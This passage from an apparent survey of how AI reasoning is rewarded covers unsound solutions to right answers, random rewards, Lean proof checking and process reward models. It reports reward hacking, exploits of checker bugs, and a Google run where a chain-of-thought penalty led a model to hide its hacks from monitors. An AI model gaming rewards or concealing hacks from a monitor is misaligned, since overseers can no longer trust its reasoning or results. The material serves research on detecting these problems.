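| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
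| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

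Some of these are minor, such as the missing check on x, for which a teacher might take off one mark. *Miracle steps* are more worrying, because the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the reasoning.

Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For AIME problems, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The correct answer was on the model's list for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution.

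The researchers think the model probably memorised many of the answers from its original training data. If its derivation fails, it can still give the memorised answer, and rewarding the final answer reinforces this. The experiment shows that the model could produce the answers without reasoning, but not whether it had memorised them. A model might also use cues in the question to narrow down the possibilities.

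Mang and colleagues also tested leading models from 2025 on 32 problems, chosen because every correct answer the small model gave to them had relied on unsound reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer by unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 cases (13.8%), Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25 (48%). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, and newer models may do better.

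Their remedy was to score the whole solution against a list of criteria written for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved by sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% for the model trained on final answers to 62.6% for the model trained with these criteria. Miracle steps became 71% less common. If only final answers had been counted, the model trained on them would have appeared to solve about 58% of the problems, more than twice its real figure.

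Unsound reasoning behind a correct answer matters little to someone who needs only the answer. But developers train on competition problems partly in the hope that a model will learn to reason in ways that help with proofs and other questions that have no answer key. If half of the rewarded solutions are unsound, developers may also be training the model to skip the difficult parts.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

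A model's written argument may be sound and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), using a Qwen model with three billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation.

The first measure cuts the reasoning off at each token and makes the model answer immediately. If the final answer is already as likely near the start as at the end, the reasoning in between did not change it. The second measure removes any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model, which answers once with the original question and once without it. If the two answers match, the reasoning was clear enough to follow without the question.

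RLVR made the model more accurate, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer in 18 tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer those kinds of tasks without reasoning, it improved about as much. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had increased by more than 50 points.

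This is a problem for a judge that reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer, because the model might have reached the answer before writing the reasoning. But the result may not carry over to larger models on harder problems. A three-billion-parameter model could learn shortcuts for many of these puzzles, while few models can solve an olympiad problem without writing out the steps.

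The problem also seems fixable. Training on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without changing accuracy or requiring worked solutions.

### The puzzle of random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In theory, the policy should learn nothing about correctness from random rewards, because a right answer is no more likely to earn one than a wrong answer, so the difference a − b is zero. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on 2025 AIME problems.

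Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was responsible. Even when the rewards are random, clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to work well for mathematics. On this account, training only made the model use that style more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems during training. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, its performance stayed flat or made small, unstable gains,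 and with inverted rewards it quickly collapsed.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B also gained from training on incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models didn't. But the signs of memorised answers were weaker in Qwen3-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and finds gains in some strong models outside the Qwen family too. It also cites experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement.

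The test with new arithmetic problems seems the most informative, because the model can't have memorized the answers, and the gains from random rewards disappear. Clipping or a model's strength could still play some part elsewhere. In either case, random rewards can only bring out what a model already has, so they can't teach a judge or a policy what a correct answer looks like.

The dispute also casts doubt on other results. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, often on mathematics problems older than the model. If random rewards can add 21 points on such a test, a five-point gain from a new method may have nothing to do with its more sophisticated reward. Whatever causes the gains from random rewards could also explain some of the apparent tolerance for noisy rewards.

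### A thousand attempts at the same task

A checkable result may not be enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. Programming tasks are grindable because a thousand copies of a model can each work on the same code in a separate container, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

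Patel gives shopping or booking travel on a computer as an example of a task that is hard to practice at scale. It's easy to check whether the right item was ordered, but progress at the time had been much slower than in mathematics or code. Amazon would notice and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites for practice, but that takes a lot of work. Patel expects this obstacle to shrink as models get better at building the copies themselves, and mentions other reasons for the slow progress, such as a lack of good training data with images.

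Karpathy had made a similar point in a passage that Willison posted in November 2025. To practise a task, a model needs an environment that resets, allows many attempts with little effort, and gives a reward. Wei's conditions for an easy task, discussed earlier, mostly concern the effort of checking an answer, while Karpathy and Patel also consider the effort of making each attempt.

Patel thinks the requirement is hardest to meet for goals such as winning a court case or building a business. The result is eventually clear enough, but it takes months or years, and nobody can rerun the same case a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. Developers hope that skills learned on millions of repeatable tasks will carry over to such work, but Patel regards that as an open question, and it was still open at the end of 2026.

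The treatment plan has the same problem, because doctors can't treat the same patient a thousand times from the same starting point. A model can attempt the same theorem thousands of times using only computing power, but a proof has no final answer to check against an answer key.

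## What does a formal proof checker settle, and what does it leave open?

A formal proof checker needs no answer key, because it checks each step of an argument against the rules of a formal language. Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduced it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The main reason to choose Lean, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), is Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can build on.

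### A statement and its proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. A and B can be any two claims, and h is a proof that both are true (∧ means "and"). The conclusion is that B and A are both true. The second line is the proof. It combines the right half of h, which proves B, with the left half, which proves A, in that order.

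If the author had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, Lean would have rejected the proof, because the first position needs a proof of B and h.left proves A. A small program called the *kernel* catches such errors by working out what each piece of a proof establishes and comparing it with what the next piece requires. A research proof may have millions of pieces, but the kernel checks them all in the same way.

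People seldom write every piece of a proof themselves. They use commands that search for the pieces, or ask a language model to write the proof. It doesn't matter how unreliable these tools are, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs is a natural fit for AI.

### How close it comes to having no false positives

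When right answers are rare enough, even a fairly accurate judge accepts more wrong answers than right ones. A checker that accepts no wrong proofs avoids this problem, however rare the right ones are. This is a big advantage on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

However, the checker rejects a lot of good work. A correct proof in ordinary prose gets no credit until someone translates it into Lean, and the checker rejects any proof that is missing a detail. Translation used to take experts a long time, but Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

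The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that AI agents are very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this without being told to. The worry is still reasonable for training, because reinforcement learning would reinforce any exploit that earned a reward.

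The main defence against kernel bugs is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's supervision. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A compiler bug could also still cause errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. A false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each of these programs, whereas repeated checks by one language model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

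### How AlphaProof learned from the checker

Google DeepMind used Lean as the source of reward for AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a separate geometry system. *Nature* published the company's paper on this in November 2025, according to Lean's website. The training had three main parts:

1. A language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements, which produced millions of exercises.
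2. For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof. A network suggested the next step, Lean carried it out and returned what was left to prove, and the search continued from the most promising positions, much as a chess program explores moves.
3. When Lean accepted a complete proof, training made the network more likely to suggest the steps in it. The improved network could then solve harder exercises.

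Translation errors did little harm in training. If the translator dropped a condition and made a statement false, AlphaProof could still learn from disproving it. But at the competition, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated those problems by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, though it needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A reward for final answers would have been much weaker, since a model can often guess the answer to an olympiad problem, whereas Lean also requires a proof that no other answer works.

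A policy learns nothing from a problem when the checker rejects all its proofs, just as it learns nothing in GRPO from a group of eight wrong answers. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, some of them easier, and trained on those first. This worked because Lean could check proofs of the variations without an answer key, although each variation still needed a formal statement.

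### Proofs too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper that a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, reading that many pages would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

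Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day. One independent kernel finished in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). It had to check about 1.5 million definitions and theorems, by the count in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

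| Question | Result for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and specialists had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found a match |
| Could it rely on a bug in the kernel? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

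Sutherland and Rubinstein also checked which axioms Alpöge's proof uses. Lean lets an author add new axioms, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that Claude had helped shorten to about 76,000 lines. It proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. Around the same time, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared online. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, though the proof could still have been wrong if they had found none.

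Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23, each with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n grid of numbers. It holds that no fixed power of n is enough to cover the additions and multiplications this takes as n grows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds, which we can rewrite as

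Anthropic: n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))  OpenAI: n^(c·(log n)^(1/4))

where c is some positive constant, not necessarily the same in both. The exponents keep growing with n, so both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power. Anthropic's grows faster and is the stronger result, but the kernel returns the same pass for both.

### The withdrawn papers

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Buzzard, none of the three had Lean code.

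That is expected, but it is weak evidence on its own, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake and a randomly chosen paper had about a 55% chance of having no code. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is how the kernel works, since it would have rejected the wrong sign. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

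The Lean code that accompanies a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have thought Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

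### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. On Xena, Buzzard shows how easy it is to misstate this theorem in Lean. His short version looks right, but it lets a, b and c be any natural number, and in Lean those include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true. An AI system that tried to settle it would correctly disprove it, and someone might then wrongly announce that Fermat's last theorem is false.

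A mistake in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose a translation of a geometry problem accidentally requires one side of a triangle to be both longer than 2 and shorter than 1. No such triangle exists, so every claim about it is true, and the kernel will accept a two-line proof of whatever the problem asked, even though that proof does not solve the original problem. A policy that writes its own statements could learn during training to produce contradictory ones, because they are the easiest way to earn a pass. It is much safer to set the statement before the policy starts.

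The meaning of a formal statement also depends on its definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the definitions behind Mathlib's short statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Other theorems have much less of this groundwork. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

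Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense, because a mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. But a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove. People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about it, such as the known size of a particular group.

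Auditing the statement is usually far less work than auditing the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so nobody had to read Alpöge's 17 million lines to see what the proof established. But when the definitions are new, a person or another model still has to judge whether they mean what the author intended, and Lean can't check that judgement.

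### What a pass doesn't explain

A kernel also can't check whether anyone will learn something from a proof. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they understood why. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, from November 22, is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems, came with a Lean certificate too. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper presenting the proof impossible to read without AI help. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her complaints about irrelevant citations and a "crazy recursive construction". If the reward depends only on whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof, it gives the model no incentive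 to write more clearly, and someone would need to judge the explanation separately.

A proof checker can't settle whether a theorem was worth proving or how quickly mathematics should be formalised, however many proofs it verifies. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are more hopeful about AI in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

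### Outside mathematics

Software is the clearest other use of proof checkers. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Compression suits formal proof well because its main requirement, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, is easy to state. It is much harder to write down what would make a news feed or a hiring tool correct.

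In medicine, law and policy, formal statements can cover only small parts of most questions. Lean could confirm that a dosing program never exceeds a given limit, or that a benefits calculator follows a published formula. It couldn't determine whether a driver took "reasonable care", because people have to interpret that phrase in each case, or whether a rent cap is good policy, because that depends on uncertain predictions and on whose interests matter most.

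For the patient with the bleeding ulcer, someone could state assumptions in Lean about the risk of a stroke, the risk of another bleed and the patient's priorities, and then prove that restarting the drug after ten days is best. Lean's kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from them. Two doctors who disagreed about the plan would probably accept the proof and keep arguing about the assumptions.

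## Does grading each step of the reasoning work better than grading the result?

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution and learns only from whether the final answer was right. A *process reward model* scores every step. If a 12-step solution goes wrong at step 7, an outcome label marks all 12 steps as a failure, while step labels show where the mistake is. Step scores could also lower the reward for a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

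For a question x and the first t steps of a solution, a typical process reward model returns a number r_t between 0 and 1. Training compares r_t with a label z_t, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one:

loss = −z_t log r_t − (1 − z_t) log(1 − r_t)

To score a whole solution, developers usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest. If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, multiplying gives 0.25 and taking the lowest gives 0.30. The difficulty is getting labels for each step, which can come from people, from sampled continuations or indirectly from final answers.

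### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested both kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on each step, with less labeling. But among solutions with the right answer, the share that contained a reasoning error fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%, and reaching that rate required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them.

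Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, because those show the most about its mistakes. They then used a process model trained on these labels to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two models had trained on different solutions, but the process model also did better in smaller experiments where both trained on the same solutions.

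These results favored process supervision, but its labels are expensive. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, note that solutions in two popular tests average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, and each step needs its own label. They also doubt that people can keep labeling as problems get harder. A labeler who can't follow a valid but unusual step may mark it wrong, and the reward model then learns to penalize it.

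### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces the labeler with repeated sampling. A language model receives the question and the solution up to a certain step, then completes the solution several times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the reference answer, so a step scores 3/8 if three out of eight do.

Take the earlier question of how many primes there are between 10 and 20, and compare it with a very hard problem. The counts here are invented:

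| Latest step | Is it true? | Continuations that reach the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The only candidates are 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19." | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| "All five of these are prime." | no | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| A correct first step in a very hard problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The second step is false, but most continuations correct it using the fact that 15 is 3 × 5. The third is true, but the model can't finish the problem from there. So the score measures the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is true. It also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger model corrects more mistakes. Some continuations may reach the right answer by a miracle step, which raises the scores of the steps before it.

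The chance of success is useful for search, just as a chess program can use the chance that a position leads to a win. But someone reading a proof wants to know whether each step is true, and this method can score a false step higher than a true one.

An estimate from eight continuations is also noisy. If the real chance of success is 5%, all eight fail about 66% of the time, and the step looks hopeless. Labeling is slow too, since a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. OmegaPRM, which Zheng and colleagues describe, looks for the first error by repeatedly splitting the solution in half. With 16 steps, it tests about four positions, which takes about 32 continuations. This shortcut works only if the chance of success stays low after the first error, so it fails when the model repairs its mistakes.

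### Step scores without step labels

PRIME, a method from 2025, derives step scores from outcome labels alone. It uses the implicit reward model described earlier, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum:

r(x, y) = Σ_t λ log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t))

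Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. The scoring model π is trained only on whether complete answers were right, but each token has its own term. Adding the terms within a step gives that step's score. Suppose λ = 1 and training has made the first step of a solution twice as probable, left the second unchanged and made the third a quarter as probable. The steps then score 0.69, 0 and −1.39, which add up to −0.69.

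This requires almost nothing beyond the outcome labels, and PRIME keeps updating the scoring model on the policy's latest attempts. But the outcome label constrains only the total. In a single solution, the −1.39 could fall on a good step and the total would be the same. The model has to learn which steps are at fault from similar steps in many right and wrong solutions. The sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in implicit reward models could distort the step scores here too.

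### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench*, a test from the end of 2024, made it possible to compare these sources of labels. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first wrong step. A judge must name that step, or recognise that there isn't one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues collected results for many models, including these:

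| Judge | Source of step labels | Grade-school problems | Olympiad problems | Average over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | sampled continuations | 47.9 | 24.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | continuations, filtered by a judge | 82.4 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| o1-mini | none (a general reasoning model) | 93.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

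The second and third models come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its paper *Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on labels from continuations alone generalised worse than models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. The team therefore kept only solutions for which the continuations and a judge agreed on where the error was. The third model did better than the second, though the two were also trained on different amounts of data.

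The team also questioned the best-of-N tests on which process models had scored well. These tests count a right answer as a success even if the steps behind it are flawed, so a process model loses points when it correctly rejects such an answer.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat every process reward model in the survey's table without any special training for the task, which casts some doubt on the value of training such models. The best of them averaged 76.0. o1-mini could reason at length before giving a verdict, while the other three judges in the table above return numbers without writing any analysis. The process model that did badly on Hard2Verify had done well on *ProcessBench*, so a good score on *ProcessBench* doesn't guarantee a good score on harder material.

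### Fourteen subjects

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained outcome and process models under the same conditions and tested them on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. They built two versions of each type, one that returns a score directly and a generative one that writes an analysis first.

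In mathematics, with steps labeled by people, the earlier results held. Among the models that score directly, the process model chose better answers than the outcome model. Across the 14 subjects, these two models were about equal. The generative outcome model was the most reliable overall, and the generative process model did worse than the other three.

Solution length explains part of this. Suppose a process model wrongly rejects a correct step 2% of the time, independently at each step. It then accepts 82% of correct 10-step solutions, but only 36% of those with 50 steps and 13% of those with 100. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for step scores that are multiplied together. Multiplying the scores adds their logarithms, and the errors in those logarithms add up too. Under fairly weak conditions, the expected squared error in the log of the total score grows at least in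 proportion to the number of steps.

The paper also proves that an outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit, but the proof relies on an assumption about how much that error varies, so the measurements are more convincing. As solutions got longer, both process models lost considerably more accuracy than the outcome models did.

Noisy labels matter too. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a language model had labeled the steps in the 14 subjects. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped step labels in the mathematics data, the process model that scores directly got much worse. The generative process model tolerated the noise, but its training data was skewed toward short solutions. It learned from written analyses, and the researchers kept an analysis only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels, which was rare for long solutions.

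Process models also handle corrections badly. Their training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong, but reasoning models often correct their mistakes. In *ProcessBench*, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step and still had the right final answer. Process models did particularly poorly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones.

In that last result, the researchers counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct. Some of the 15.3% are real corrections, but others may have reached the right answer by luck, and an outcome model gets credit for accepting both. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how to pick the right option in an exam, but much weaker evidence about how to recognise a sound argument. Still, the outcome models did use the intermediate steps, since their accuracy dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced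 those steps with steps from other solutions.

At least one result points in the other direction. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, instead of whether it is correct, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics. The ability to judge coherence probably transfers between subjects more easily than subject knowledge does. But a model that judges only coherence could give a high score to a treatment plan based on an incorrect measure of kidney function, as long as the plan follows coherently from it.

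### Turning step scores into a reward

Another problem with using step scores to train a policy is how to combine them. If the reward is their sum, a solution with three steps that score 0.9 each gets 2.7. A policy can add seven true but empty steps, such as "So x is 5, as found above", at 0.99 each, and raise the total to 9.63 for the same argument. Zheng and colleagues describe PURE, a method that uses the lowest step score instead. The padded solution then gets 0.9, the same as the original. But if one step in a long, correct solution is mistakenly given a low score, the whole solution gets a low reward.

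What counts as a step is also unclear. Most systems start a new step at each line break. This works reasonably well for algebra, but a line from the middle of a program may mean little without the lines around it.

A more cautious method uses the step scores only to choose training examples. PROF, Ye and colleagues' proposed remedy for right answers reached by unsound reasoning, drops solutions whose step scores conflict with their result, such as a right answer with poor steps. The reward still comes from the final answer, so a policy gains less by writing steps that merely look good.

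Overall, Zheng and colleagues rate process models better than outcome models at locating errors and guiding a search, but worse on cost, generalisation and resistance to reward hacking. The rating on reward hacking depends on the outcome score coming from a check against a known answer. A learned outcome model lacks this protection when it judges an answer to a new question.

### Checking claims against the facts

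In a few domains, a program can check the steps without a learned judge. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *verifiable process supervision* and test it on chess, where a strong engine can evaluate almost any claim about a position.

They first trained language models on 10,000 positions with analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three candidate moves and includes specific claims about them, such as which piece a move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win afterwards. The fixed format lets a simple program find every claim and compare it with the engine's output. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the models for both the final move and the accuracy of the claims. They rewarded a comparison group only for the move.

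| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win chance (points) | Move matches the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 22 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 35 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 73 | 31.2% |
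| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 29 | 98.5% |

When only the move was rewarded, both models played much better but analysed positions worse. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model began to list the same candidate move more than once, so it compared an average of 1.65 different moves instead of 2.20. Rewarding the claims fixed most of these problems.

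Some claims are much harder to get right than others, so the method shifts the reward toward the weakest kind. If μ_k is the model's recent average score on claims of type k, that type's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − μ_k)/T)

where T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 0.5, a type on which the model averages 0.9 gets 27% of the weight, and one on which it averages 0.4 gets 73%. For models that had started with a million example positions instead of 10,000, this reduced the error in win chance by 15% compared with fixed weights.

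Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model on grade-school mathematics. Final-answer accuracy was 76.0% when they rewarded only the answer and 76.3% when they also rewarded correct arithmetic and consistency between the reasoning and the answer. But the share of arithmetic claims that were correct rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

More accurate analysis hardly changed how often the models found the right move or answer, which is a little disappointing for anyone who hoped that sound reasoning would lead to better results. The written analysis might also be more a record of the decision than its cause, since a model can make the two match by giving the highest number to the move it was already going to choose. The estimates of the chance of winning are still off by 22 points, which is a lot. But more accurate analysis clearly helps readers who have to rely on it.

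The method needs an outside source of truth for each claim. For the treatment plan, one again exists for only a few facts, such as the result of the patient's last kidney test. In a prose proof, the most important claims usually lack such a source.

### When a model learns not to mention it

Any reward that depends on written reasoning creates training pressure to change what the policy writes. Suppose a shortcut, such as writing code that only passes the visible tests, scores 0.3 more than doing the task honestly, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A policy that mentions the shortcut it takes now scores 0.2 less than it would for honest work. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which still scores 0.3 more.

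Google found this effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

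If signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were later 126, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this run as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

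Grading the reasoning doesn't always make it noticeably harder to monitor. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, during some training of its released models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well people can monitor that reasoning, though OpenAI expects one under enough training pressure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences…”* and noted that Anthropic had made similar mistakes. The harm probably depends on how often and how strongly the reasoning affects the grade.

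Process reward models pose a similar risk. A model that gives every false start a low score trains the policy to stop writing down its false starts, even those it would have corrected. Rewarding true claims, as in the chess experiments, is safer in one respect, because a policy can't get the reward by leaving the claims out.

For proofs, developers can keep the working notes separate from the finished argument. A grader can then score every step of the argument without seeing the notes, since a proof has to stand on its own anyway. Google's results give this approach some support. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

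## Can a model that reasons before it scores serve as the judge?

A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes an analysis of an answer before it scores it. It can redo a calculation, look for a counterexample to a doubtful step, and write more when the proof is harder, unlike a reward model that reads a proof once and returns a number. OpenAI's o1-mini worked this way when it beat every process reward model at finding the first mistake in a solution.

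### Writing the analysis first

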